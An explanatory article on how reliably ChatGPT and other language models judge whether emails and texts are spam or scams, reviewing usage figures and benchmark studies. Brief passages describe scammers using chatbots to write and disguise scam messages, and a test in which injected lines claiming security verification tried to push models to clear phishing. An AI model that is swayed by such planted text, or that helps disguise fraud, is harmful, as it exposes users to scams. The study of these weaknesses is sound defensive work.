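# Using ChatGPT to judge whether a message is spam: how far to trust its verdict, its confidence and its reasons

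## What happens when you ask a chatbot whether a message is spam?

People who receive a suspicious email or text message often paste it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask whether it is spam or a scam. Spam means unwanted bulk or deceptive messages. Phishing is a narrower term for messages in which the sender poses as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or data. The chatbot returns a verdict, such as spam, legitimate or uncertain, usually with a list of reasons and sometimes with a confidence score. It runs on a language model, a general-purpose program trained to predict the next piece of text.

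In *We asked ChatGPT if this unsolicited email is a scam*, staff at the consumer news site ConsumerAffairs pasted an email into ChatGPT and asked whether it was legitimate. The email had a "View Document" link, mentioned a second-quarter bonus, and said the sender was on a list of safe senders. ChatGPT advised them to treat it as a scam. The warning signs it listed were odd phrasing, missing punctuation, a link with no explanation of the document, the bonus as bait, and a reassurance about the sender that Microsoft does not add in that form. When the staff asked what the scammers wanted, ChatGPT described a fake document viewer with a login page that would steal the reader's password. It recommended deleting the email, and changing the password if anyone had already typed it in.

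The chatbot's reply used the words "almost certainly" and gave no confidence figure. If a user asks for a number, the chatbot will write something like "95%". The "almost certainly" applied only if the reader did not work with the company and was not expecting a bonus document, two facts that the recipient knew but the email did not contain. The chatbot predicted the fake login page from the type of message, as the article doesn't mention anyone opening the link. ConsumerAffairs nevertheless answered the question in its headline with an unqualified "It is".

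### How many people do this

Nearly all the usage figures come from OpenAI. In its September 2025 newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs estimated that "scam checks" accounted for around 15 million messages a month worldwide. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a case study published days later, gives a less precise figure of "millions of times a month" and estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them.

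OpenAI's later numbers are far larger. Digital Trends reported that a global study by the company counted about 131.4 million scam checks a week from an estimated 24.7 million users, or a little over five per user. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to La Nación's *OpenAI asegura que las consultas en ChatGPT ya equivalen al 20%*, so roughly 2% of them ask about a scam in a given week.

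Taken at face value, the two estimates imply growth from 15 million a month to about 570 million, or 38-fold. ChatGPT's audience grew far less than that. Some of the rise may be real, but the estimates probably measure different things. One counts messages and the other counts "checks", a term that neither the newsletter nor Digital Trends defines. Digital Trends also writes that phishing related to online shopping makes up almost a quarter of the inquiries, "approximately 6 million checks each week". A quarter of the 131.4 million weekly checks would be about 33 million. Six million is a quarter of the 24.7 million users, so somebody has probably confused users with checks.

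The number of people looks steadier. Stubbs told News 5 Cleveland it was about 25 million a week, and K99.1 FM's *How to use AI to spot red flags in suspicious emails* repeats that figure and adds 132,000 weekly users in Ohio. Both outlets are repeating OpenAI's own estimate, so they do not confirm it independently. In a poll of 1,034 US adults that OpenAI cited in its 2025 newsletter, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older Americans had. OpenAI has tried to reach that older group with a tutorial video, OpenAI Academy's *Using ChatGPT to Spot Scams* (2025), which names urgent language, secrecy and suspicious links as common warning signs. In September 2026 it added workshops with AARP, the American organisation for older people. *OpenAI Brings AI Scam Training to Older Americans* (Puri, 2026) reports their launch and notes that ChatGPT cannot independently verify that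 a message is genuine.

OpenAI's newsletter suggested pasting the message, uploading a screenshot or describing a phone call, then asking "Does this look like a scam?" According to Digital Trends, 57.6% of users neither paste nor upload anything and explain the situation in their own words. (News 5 Cleveland reports that Stubbs said "more than 50%" describe the situation or upload an image, which is a different group.) If Digital Trends is right, the model usually judges a retelling, which tends to leave out the exact web address and odd spelling and to include the user's own suspicions. Researchers who test chatbots on spam generally supply the full text, so their results apply most directly to the minority who paste.

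### From prompt to verdict

The text given to the model, called the prompt, includes the user's question and the message to be judged. The chatbot's software adds standing instructions, the earlier conversation and sometimes web search results. Most users supply no labelled examples of spam and legitimate mail. Researchers call classification without such examples zero-shot classification.

The software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual web address may break into a dozen. The model then uses the whole sequence to score every token in its vocabulary by how well that token would continue the text. These scores depend on numbers inside the model that were set during training. The training text included a great deal of writing about fraud, so a prompt containing an urgent demand to confirm a bank account raises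 the scores of words like "scam". After that initial training, developers trained the model further to produce answers that people or automated graders rate highly.

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature, then

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a user demands a one-word answer, only "spam" and "legitimate" have scores high enough to matter, and "spam" leads by 2. At a temperature of 1, "spam" gets a probability of 88% and "legitimate" 12%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 98% against 2%, and raising it to 2 narrows it to 73% against 27%.

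The software then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With a random draw at a temperature of 1, about one attempt in eight would label this same message legitimate. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Everything in the reply comes out of this same cycle, including the percentage and the list of warning signs. When a chatbot writes "95% sure", those characters are a likely continuation of the text so far. They are not a reading of the 88% in the example above, which a person using the ordinary ChatGPT app never sees. (Some models do let developers retrieve token probabilities.)

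If the reply starts with the verdict, the model generates its reasons from text that already includes that verdict, so it is likely to list reasons that support it. Many recent models produce a long stretch of working text before the visible answer, so some of the reasoning comes before the verdict. Even then, no step compares the written reasons with the computation that produced the verdict, so the reasons can sound right and still be wrong.

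### How an ordinary spam filter differs

The filter in an email service does a narrower job. Its developers train it on large numbers of messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate, and it learns a weight for each of many features, such as particular words, the number of links, or a mismatch between the address a link displays and the one it leads to. Much of the information it can use comes from outside the body of the message, including the reputation of the server that sent the email, technical checks on whether the sender's domain authorised it, and the number of other recipients who have reported the same message. A simple filter adds up the weights of the features present and uses a formula to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1.

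The operator of a spam filter chooses a score threshold, perhaps 0.9, above which messages go to the junk folder. Raising it sends less legitimate mail to junk but lets more spam through. The same message with the same sender data gets the same score until someone retrains or updates the filter. A person who pastes an email into a chatbot has no such threshold to adjust and usually leaves out most of the sender data.

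The two approaches can also work together. In *Combating the recent spate of spam posts*, a moderator of the Scientific Python discussion forum described a surge of spam that had slipped past Akismet, the forum's spam detection service. The moderator began experimenting with a filter based on a language model, and it flagged the posts it was tested on, which were some of those Akismet had missed. The moderator was hopeful, but also switched on human review for topics started by new users and for messages arriving by email.

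That precaution was sensible because the trial used only posts already known to be spam, so a filter that flagged every post on the forum would also have passed.

### Four ways a verdict can turn out

To test a filter or a chatbot properly, a tester needs both legitimate messages and spam, and must count four outcomes. The numbers below are invented and describe a batch of 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam.

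| | Labelled spam | Labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually spam** | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) |
| **Actually legitimate** | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correctly cleared) |

Recall is the share of actual spam that is labelled spam, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of messages labelled spam that are spam, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages labelled spam, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of spam in the whole batch, here 10%.

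Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94.5% in this example. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled every message legitimate would score 90% and catch no spam.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With recall at 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, precision rises from 67% when 10% of messages are spam to 95% when half are. If only 1% are spam, precision falls to 15%, so most of the messages flagged as spam are legitimate. A verdict of "legitimate" becomes less reliable as spam becomes more common. About 1% of messages labelled legitimate are really spam when the base rate is 10%, but nearly 10% are when it is 50%. For someone about to send money, mistaking spam for a legitimate message is likely to cost more than the reverse.

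Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the messages people bring to ChatGPT is spam. It is probably well above the share in an ordinary inbox, since people ask about messages that already bother them. But the mail provider's filter has usually removed the crudest spam, and the rest may be harder to judge. A precision figure from a researcher's collection of emails therefore doesn't directly apply to someone asking about one doubtful text message.

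OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT's performance fill in little of the table. News 5 Cleveland reported that the company's testing had found ChatGPT reliable at identifying scams, but gave no figures. In its 2025 case study, OpenAI wrote that for every scam operation it described, it had seen the model help people identify the scam correctly. Those cases belong in the "caught" cell, but they don't show how many people described the same scams and got a reassuring answer, or how often ChatGPT flagged a genuine message from a bank.

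Chatbot replies are also hard to fit into the table. Stubbs told News 5 Cleveland that ChatGPT gives people a "personalized risk assessment" instead of a simple yes or no. That may well be more useful to the user, but a tester has to decide whether to count "be careful with this one" as spam, as legitimate or as no verdict, and the choice can change the results.

### What a chatbot can report about itself

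Besides a verdict on the message, users also ask a chatbot how sure it is, why it decided as it did, and whether it wrote the text. All three answers are assessments of the chatbot itself, and a chatbot that is good at spotting spam could still get any of them wrong.

Stated confidence is the probability or score a chatbot writes when someone asks how sure it is. One verdict can't show whether "90%" was justified, so a tester has to collect many verdicts that came with that figure and count how many were right. If about nine in ten were, the confidence is well calibrated at that level. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time but always writes "70%" is accurate but poorly calibrated.

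Checking a self-explanation, the reasons a model gives for its own verdict, requires a different kind of test. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually determined the verdict. The missing punctuation in the ConsumerAffairs email may have been a real flaw and a fair warning sign, but ChatGPT might have returned the same verdict if the punctuation had been correct. To find out, someone would have to correct only the punctuation and ask again. A slightly altered version like this is called a counterfactual.

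Scammers use chatbots too, so someone who receives a suspicious message might paste it into ChatGPT and ask, "Did you write this?" In its 2025 case study, OpenAI described scam centres, likely in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used its models to translate and write messages. Some operators told the model to remove em dashes, apparently to hide that a machine had written the text. ChatGPT has little to go on except style when asked whether it wrote a message, because a new conversation does not normally give it access to what it wrote for other people. Even a correct "yes" would not settle whether the message was spam, because banks, delivery companies and friends also use chatbots to write messages.

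## How often is the verdict right?

In published tests, language models given no labelled examples usually catch between 80% and 98% of spam, phishing or scam messages. The share of legitimate messages they wrongly flag varies much more, from 0.2% to over 50%. Nearly all these tests allow only two answers, spam or not spam.

### ChatGPT against trained classifiers

Si, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, in *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT for Spam Email Detection*. They told it to pretend to be an expert in detecting junk mail and to answer "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). GPT-3.5 sometimes answered "neutral" or "ambiguous" instead, so they added an instruction to rule out the impossible answer in difficult cases and choose the other one.

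For comparison, the researchers trained five conventional classifiers on 80% of an English dataset of 5,572 messages and tested them on the rest. The best was BERT, a small language model that developers often adapt for sorting text, which was right 99% of the time. The least accurate was naive Bayes, a decades-old method based on how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages, but even that reached 96%. GPT-3.5 was right 83% of the time without examples and 86% with five labelled examples in the prompt. Only 13% of the messages were spam, so a program that labelled everything legitimate would have scored 87%, slightly higher than GPT-3.5.

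The paper gives recall as an average over the two classes, which hides the kind of mistake GPT-3.5 was making. Its figures are enough to recover it approximately. If *r* is the share of spam caught and *s* is the share of legitimate messages correctly cleared, the zero-shot results mean that

(*r* + *s*) / 2 = 0.86 and 0.134*r* + 0.866*s* = 0.83

Solving these gives *r* ≈ 0.90 and *s* ≈ 0.82, so GPT-3.5 caught about 90% of the spam and flagged about 18% of the legitimate messages.

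The ranking reversed on a Chinese dataset. GPT-3.5 scored 84% without examples and 89% with five, while none of the trained classifiers got above 76%. But the dataset had only 58 messages, half for training and half for testing, so a lead of 13 points comes to about four messages. Spam made up 76% of the set, so the best trained classifiers had learned next to nothing from their 29 examples and did no better than a program that called everything spam. A chatbot needs no training set, which is an advantage where nobody has collected one.

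### Six models on text messages

In a later, larger test, Salman and Basta (*SpaLLM-Guard*, 2025) gave six models 10,000 text messages, half of them spam, from a collection that spans 2012 to 2023. The zero-shot prompt described the task and asked for "Spam" or "Ham".

| Model | Spam caught (recall) | Legitimate messages flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 0.2% |
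| DeepSeek 236B (DeepSeek) | 84.6% | 0.8% |
| Mixtral 8×7B (Mistral) | 92.0% | 16.8% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 97.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 98.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 52.4% | 47.6% |

Llama 2 70B caught almost all the spam, but only because it labelled three quarters of all the messages spam. The smaller Llama 2 did little better than chance. Mixtral followed the same pattern as GPT-3.5, catching around 90% of the spam but flagging about one legitimate message in six. GPT-4 and DeepSeek hardly ever flagged a legitimate message, but they missed about one spam message in seven.

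Salman and Basta called a model satisfactory if both its error rates were under 5%. No model met that standard without labelled messages in the prompt. With them, GPT-4 just met it, missing 4.97% of the spam, and its accuracy rose to 97.18%. Adding reasoning steps to the prompt raised its accuracy to 97.60%.

The best result came from fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on labelled examples of one task. After fine-tuning on other messages from the same collection, Mixtral was right 98.61% of the time, and both its error rates were below 2%. Mixtral was evidently able to separate spam from legitimate texts but needed examples of how this collection labels them.

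That figure may make the model look better than it is, because the researchers split the collection at random into training and test messages. Spammers send the same text with small changes to thousands of people, so near-copies of a test message could easily have been in the training set. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark with three labels instead of two and found that general models handled unfamiliar scams better than fine-tuned ones did. In any case, someone who pastes a message into ChatGPT gets the general model.

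### What a "spam" verdict is worth

Mixtral's zero-shot figures show how much precision depends on the share of messages that are spam. Suppose it judges 1,000 messages, 100 of them spam. With a recall of 91.95%, it flags 92 of the spam messages. With a false positive rate of 16.82%, it also flags 151 of the 900 legitimate ones. Of its 243 flags, 92 are right, a precision of 38%. If 500 of the messages are spam, the same rates give 460 correct flags and 84 false ones, a precision of about 85%.

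The next table extends the calculation to a base rate of 80% and to GPT-4. It also shows how often a message the model cleared is really spam.

| Share of spam | Mixtral: flags that are right | Mixtral: cleared messages that are spam | GPT-4: flags that are right | GPT-4: cleared messages that are spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 50% | 85% | 9% | 99.8% | 13% |
| 80% | 96% | 28% | 99.9% | 36% |

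A company that ran all its incoming email through a model would be near the top row. The lower rows fit a person who asks only about messages that already look odd, since half or more of those may be spam. For that person, a verdict of "spam" is usually right, even from a model with as many false alarms as Mixtral. But if 80% of the messages were spam, more than a third of the ones GPT-4 cleared would be spam.

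Even the lower rows probably overstate the precision of Mixtral's flags. Salman and Basta measured the false positive rate on a broad mixture of legitimate texts, most of which nobody would think to check. The legitimate messages that people ask about are strange ones, such as an unexpected parcel notice or a real fraud alert from a bank. If Mixtral wrongly flagged 40% of those, its precision at a base rate of 50% would be 70% instead of 85%. Nobody seems to have measured the false positive rate on the messages that people bring to a chatbot.

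In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok-3 on sets of emails with different shares of phishing. With 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude 94% and Grok 88%.

The researchers then used a sample closer to real email traffic, with 9 phishing emails and 170 safe ones. GPT-4o caught 8 of the 9 but also flagged 17 safe emails, so its precision was 32%. Claude also caught 8 and raised only 4 false alarms, for a precision of 67%. Grok caught all 9 but raised 41 false alarms, for a precision of 18%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 90%, lower than the 95% a program would score by calling every email safe. The recall figures are very rough because each of the nine phishing emails changes recall by 11 percentage points. The false positive rates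 are more reliable because they are based on 170 emails.

Three models tested on 20 phishing emails and 180 safe ones had precision between 34% and 84%, depending on the model and the prompt. One prompt listed five warning signs to look for, including an urgent tone, suspicious links and poor grammar. Another just asked for a label. All three models had lower precision with the checklist. Claude's precision fell from 84% to 68% while its recall rose from 80% to 100%, and Grok's precision halved while its recall also rose. For these two models, the checklist worked rather like a lower threshold on a spam filter. GPT-4o's precision and recall both fell. Some recall figures, such as 87.5%, cannot come from one pass over 20 phishing emails, so they are probably averages of several runs, although the paper describes single passes.

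Language also made a large difference. The researchers translated the 179 emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude's false positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other three languages, and to 30.6% in Bangla. Grok's rose from 24.1% to 43.3%, and GPT-4o's only from 10% to 13.7%. None of the models caught less phishing after translation, because they flagged more emails of every kind. Translation can make an email read oddly, so the models might do better on messages written by native Bangla speakers. Still, someone who asks about a message in Bangla should not expect the error rates measured in English.

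### More false alarms than misses

Two studies from 2026 found the same imbalance in quite different material. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2026) used Korean conversations, many of them transcripts of real scam calls from police files. The 1,426 harmless conversations included financial consultations, everyday talk and simulated calls from police officers to members of the public. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 351 of these, about a quarter, as scams. The ChatGPT version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mislabelled 38.

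The test set seems to have held about as many scams as harmless conversations. If so, Gemini's overall accuracy of 87% means it missed a few dozen scams at most, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms. Some of the harmless conversations were deliberately hard to classify. A genuine call from an investigator closely resembles a call from someone pretending to be one, and the researchers had added the simulated calls to reduce false positives in the models they trained.

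That training worked well for two models of roughly 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which each flagged only 4 of the 1,426. It did not work for every model. A fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters reached 86% accuracy, slightly less than Gemini reached without fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters reached 63%.

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested four newer models on 1,500 emails, 740 of them phishing. Three were language models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The fourth was TypeSafe AI's Jev 1.13, which returns a label and a confidence value instead of text. Recall ranged from 92% to 98% and precision from 65% to 71%. Jev scored highest on both, but its scores imply that it flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate emails, or 38%. If only 10% of the emails were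 phishing, its precision would be around 22%.

These numbers warrant more caution than their date suggests. The models received only the sender's address, the subject line, whether there was a link or an attachment, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors and the length in words, not the text of the email. Anyone would struggle to recognise a legitimate email from that information. The dataset came from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, with no documentation of how its creator had assigned the labels. Malik and colleagues also ran each model only once, so the smaller gaps between models may be due to chance. The study is useful evidence about sorting email by its metadata, but it tells us little about how well a chatbot judges a message pasted into it.

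### A test in which the misses dominated

The largest test came out the other way for most of its models. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 message exchanges from screenshots that people had posted in Reddit forums about scams between June 2020 and December 2025. The prompt began "Does this text look like a scam or not?" and asked for a one-word verdict, which is close to what an ordinary user would type. (People who suspect nothing may not ask at all. F-Secure's *AI can answer almost anything but can it spot a scam* describes an open benchmark for that situation, in which the user asks for advice without mentioning scams.)

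GPT-5 labelled 18.8% of the scams as harmless. It returned no verdict on nearly 4% of them because Microsoft's Azure service, which the researchers used to access the model, rejected the text as inappropriate, for example when it contained profanity. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of the harmless texts. The newer LLaMA 4 Scout missed more than twice as many scams. Lu and Butler write that operators of spam filters normally keep both error rates under 1%, which none of these models did.

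Mistral Fraud, which its developer had fine-tuned on invented transcripts of fraud, labelled 60.2% of the harmless texts as scams. The other three models mostly erred by missing scams. Lu and Butler conclude that language models remain too quick to flag harmless messages, but in their results only Mistral Fraud flagged large numbers of them.

Part of the explanation is the type of scam. Every model had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, in which the scammer starts with a greeting apparently meant for someone else and may not ask for anything until much later. Fake parcel and road-toll notices, which scammers copy from templates, were among the easiest to catch.

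The labels may also have inflated the number of misses. A message counted as a scam because somebody had posted it in a scam forum, but people post there when they are unsure. If some of those messages were genuine, a model that correctly said so was marked wrong. Errors in the software that read text from the screenshots could also have lowered the models' scores.

The harmless texts probably mattered more. They came from a collection of conversations about general topics that Amazon's Alexa researchers compiled, and included no bank alerts, delivery notices or appointment reminders. It is easy to tell a friendly chat from a demand for an unpaid toll, so a false positive rate of 0.5% on these texts gives little idea of how often a genuine message from a toll company would be marked as spam.

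In these tests, OpenAI's models from GPT-4 onwards generally leaned more than other models towards missing spam rather than flagging legitimate messages. GPT-4 flagged 0.2% of legitimate texts and missed 14% of spam. GPT-5 missed 19% of the Reddit scams and raised few false alarms, and GPT-4o flagged far fewer harmless Korean conversations than Gemini did. On Hasan and colleagues' English emails, however, GPT-4o had a higher false positive rate than Claude. The data differ too much between studies to rank the models firmly. But a ChatGPT user who has heard only that language models flag too many legitimate messages may put too much trust in a "not spam" verdict.

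### Easy legitimate messages and old spam

The choice of legitimate messages can distort a false positive rate in less obvious ways. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) presents a test with 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, all synthetic. In 98.4% of the legitimate ones, the link's domain matched the sender's. A model instructed to compare the two domains therefore raised very few false alarms in the benchmark. The false positive rate was much higher on legitimate emails that linked to a different domain. Real companies routinely send such emails, for instance when an outside firm handles their surveys or payments.

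Older collections have similar shortcuts. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) describes three widely used collections. Enron has about 33,000 business emails, roughly half of them spam. LingSpam has 2,827 emails, mostly from a mailing list for linguists, so a classifier could do well on it just by recognising linguistics topics. The SMS Spam Collection has 5,572 text messages, 13.4% of them spam.

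The English "email" dataset that Si and colleagues used has the same number of messages and the same share of spam as the SMS collection, so the two are almost certainly the same dataset. If so, the best-known early test of ChatGPT on English email actually used text messages. Salman and Basta's data also include the SMS collection, which makes the two studies less independent than they look.

Collections like these have been free to download for years, and companies train language models largely on text from the web. The test messages may therefore have been in a model's training data, sometimes along with their labels. If so, a correct verdict might come partly from memory, and the score would overstate how well the model handles new messages. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which appeared in October, still tests Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o on SpamAssassin emails from 2003, the Nazario phishing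 collection from 2005 and Enron emails from 2006, along with a set from 2022. The researchers removed leakage between their training and test data, which protects the results for the classifier they trained themselves but doesn't change what the commercial models were trained on.

It is hard to tell how much models' memory of public test messages has raised their scores. The clearest comparison is in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which gives zero-shot results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It was right on 78% of SpamAssassin emails and 57% of a set of modern phishing emails. Memory of the older emails would produce such a gap, but the same model scored 49% on the Enron emails, which are nearly as old as SpamAssassin and equally public. Wide availability also did little for GPT-3.5, which scored 83% on messages that had been public for about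 a decade. Memory may well raise some scores, but differences between the collections seem to matter at least as much.

Old test sets also don't reflect changes in what criminals send. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, combined 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 with an older collection. The share of invoice-themed phishing emails that asked the reader to get in touch offline, for example by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A model can do very well on a test full of fake login pages and still be poor at judging an invoice that contains only a phone number.

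The writing has probably changed as well, now that scammers can have a chatbot polish their English. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in professional business language, keeping the same requests. The three models had caught nearly all of the originals. Of the rewritten emails, Claude missed 24, GPT-4o missed 8 and Grok missed none. Grok had the most false alarms in the English tests, so it may have caught every rewritten email because it flags almost anything.

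A sender can also write for the model instead of the human reader. In another test, the researchers added lines to the rewritten emails, such as a false note that security systems had verified the source. In this form, the trick got only 1% to 3% of the emails past the models.

### Newer models and OpenAI's own testing

GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model with a two-way score in any of these studies, but ChatGPT users had newer models by late 2026. Studies published that year often tested models from 2024 and 2025, partly because studies take a long time to run and write up. Newer models may well do better, though LLaMA 4 Scout did worse than the older LLaMA 3.3. Malik and colleagues tested recent models, but only on metadata.

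Park and colleagues used a slightly later model, GPT-5.1, to sort phishing emails by theme, by the action requested and by who was impersonated. On a sample of up to 1,000 emails, it agreed almost perfectly with two security researchers, which suggests that it is very good at interpreting such messages. But every email in the sample was phishing, so the results give no false positive rate, and GPT-5.1 never had to decide whether a message was phishing.

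OpenAI presumably has better data, but it does not appear to have published the figures behind its finding that ChatGPT reliably identifies scams. Without knowing how many legitimate messages were tested and how many were wrongly flagged, readers can't tell whether "reliable" means results like GPT-4's on text messages or like Llama 2 70B's, since both models caught most of the spam. According to News 5 Cleveland, OpenAI also tested the advice ChatGPT gave with its verdicts and judged it appropriate.

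## Can the text alone show whether a message is spam?

A courier's missed-delivery notice and a scammer's copy of it can match word for word: "We tried to deliver your parcel today. Choose a new time here", followed by a link. To tell them apart, someone has to know who sent the message, where the link leads, or whether the recipient was expecting a parcel.

A better model has the same limit. Suppose ten people receive that text, seven from scammers and three from the courier. A model that reads only the wording gets the same input all ten times. The best it can do is answer "scam" every time and be wrong about the three real notices. In general, if a share *q* of identical messages is fraudulent, a model that always gives them the same answer can't be right about a larger share than the greater of *q* and 1 − *q*.

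An email carries much of the information missing from its text, and ordinary filters use it. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) lists three common checks on the sender. SPF shows whether the owner of a domain has authorised the server that sent the email. DKIM adds a digital signature that reveals tampering. DMARC lets the owner tell other mail services what to do with email that fails. Passing these checks doesn't prove that an email is legitimate, because a scammer can register a look-alike domain and set up all three for it.

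Language models can use an email's headers, the technical lines that record where it came from, when they have them. In *ChatSpamDetector* (2024), GPT-4 compared the sender's domain in the headers with the server that sent the email and with the brand's real domain. One phishing email had the name Blockchain.com in accented letters and an address at an unrelated domain, and GPT-4 recognised the imitation.

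Copying the visible part of an email into a chatbot leaves out the headers. A screenshot usually leaves out the link's address too, showing only the words on the button. That is a serious gap, because in 73% of the 2.9 million recent phishing emails that Park and colleagues analysed, the sender asked the reader to follow a link. About 5% came with a PDF, which typically contained the pretext, such as an unpaid invoice, while the email itself contained little information.

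Text messages offer even less evidence. They are short, and both companies and scammers use shortened links that hide the destination. *Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sender's phone number is also easy to fake.

### A test that allowed "uncertain"

Most accuracy studies allow only two answers. Topcuoglu and colleagues added a third label for messages that even an expert could not classify without outside information, such as the sender's address or details about the link. Annotators labelled 1,295 of the 2,742 messages scam, 645 clean and 802 uncertain.

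The researchers took 1,270 of the messages from posts on Reddit's scam forum under the heading "Is this a scam?" and 615 from Google image searches for phrases such as "fake delivery SMS". Paid online workers supplied the other 857 as screenshots. The researchers had asked these workers for legitimate messages, but the annotators labelled 279 of the screenshots as scams and 202 as uncertain. Either many workers sent in scams, knowingly or not, or the annotators misjudged genuine messages.

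The uncertain messages made up 29% of the whole set and 34% of the Reddit posts, which are probably the most similar to what people ask a chatbot about. A security company repeated some of the tests on 59,991 of its own samples, 33% of which had the uncertain label. If these figures are typical, the text alone does not show whether a message is spam in about a third of the cases where people have doubts.

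The researchers tested nine models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 (which the paper calls "ChatGPT 4o1"), Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, and four Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The main prompt told the model to classify the message as "Scam, Clean, or Uncertain" and print only the result. The researchers ran each test five times and took the majority answer. The table gives the results for five of the models.

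| Model | All messages right | Scams labelled scam | Clean messages labelled clean | Uncertain messages labelled uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 64% | 92% | 58% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 33% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 92% | 43% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 83% | 11% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 99% | 2% | 4% |

The best zero-shot result was o1's 64%. This looks poor beside the scores above 90% in many two-way tests, and the uncertain messages account for much of the difference. Multiplying o1's score on each label by the number of messages with that label gives

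0.924 × 1,295 + 0.583 × 645 + 0.229 × 802 ≈ 1,197 + 376 + 184 = 1,757

correct answers, or 64% of 2,742. Without the uncertain messages, o1 was right about 1,573 of the remaining 1,940, or 81%. Even that figure counts it as a mistake when o1 answered "uncertain" about a message the annotators found clear, which happened about 130 times. When those are left out too, the figure rises to about 87%.

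When the annotators were uncertain, o1 usually gave a firm answer, often "scam". It labelled roughly 1,820 messages scam, including about 620 that the annotators had labelled clean or uncertain. At most 269 of those 620 were clean, because o1 labelled the other 376 clean messages correctly. So it must have labelled at least 350 of the 802 uncertain messages scam.

Many of those 350 messages may have been scams. The annotators labelled them uncertain from the text alone, and nobody checked who had sent them. The 64% therefore measures agreement with the annotators, not how often o1 would have misled someone. A mistaken warning about an unclear message may also do a worried user less harm than a mistaken all-clear. But a user who reads "scam" cannot tell whether the text supports that verdict or the model guessed.

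Llama 3 8B caught 99% of the scams because it called almost everything a scam. Its overall score of 48% is barely above the 47% a program would get by always answering "scam". GPT-4 Turbo erred by answering "uncertain" more than 1,000 times and labelling only about 96 of the 2,742 messages clean.

Fake parcel notices were among the easiest scams for o1, which caught 120 of 121. But a model that called every parcel notice a scam would have caught all 121, and the researchers don't report how o1 did on real ones, so the result doesn't show that o1 could tell the two apart.

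### What the prompt could and could not fix

The main prompt didn't explain what "uncertain" meant, but a longer one told the model to write the best argument that the message was a scam and the best argument that it was clean, and to answer "uncertain" if they were about equally convincing. With the longer prompt, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 79% of the uncertain messages instead of 53%, but caught only 64% of the scams instead of 83%. Mistral 7B labelled nearly everything uncertain and caught only 10% of the scams, while o1 used "uncertain" even less often than it had with the main prompt.

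Another prompt, which listed twelve common signs of a scam, such as urgency and requests for unusual forms of payment, helped most of the models. With it, GPT-4 Turbo correctly identified 57% of the clean messages, up from 11%, but only 21% of the uncertain ones. The highest score without labelled examples was 64%, which o1 reached with the simplest prompt. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score in the prompting tests, 65%, when given ten labelled examples.

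The researchers also tried supplying some of the missing facts. They expanded shortened links, treated the 10,000 most popular domains as safe, and looked up the rest on ScamAdviser, a service that rates how trustworthy websites are. They then added a line to the prompt for each link, such as "Very Likely Safe" or "Very Likely Unsafe", and told the model to answer "scam" if any link was unsafe.

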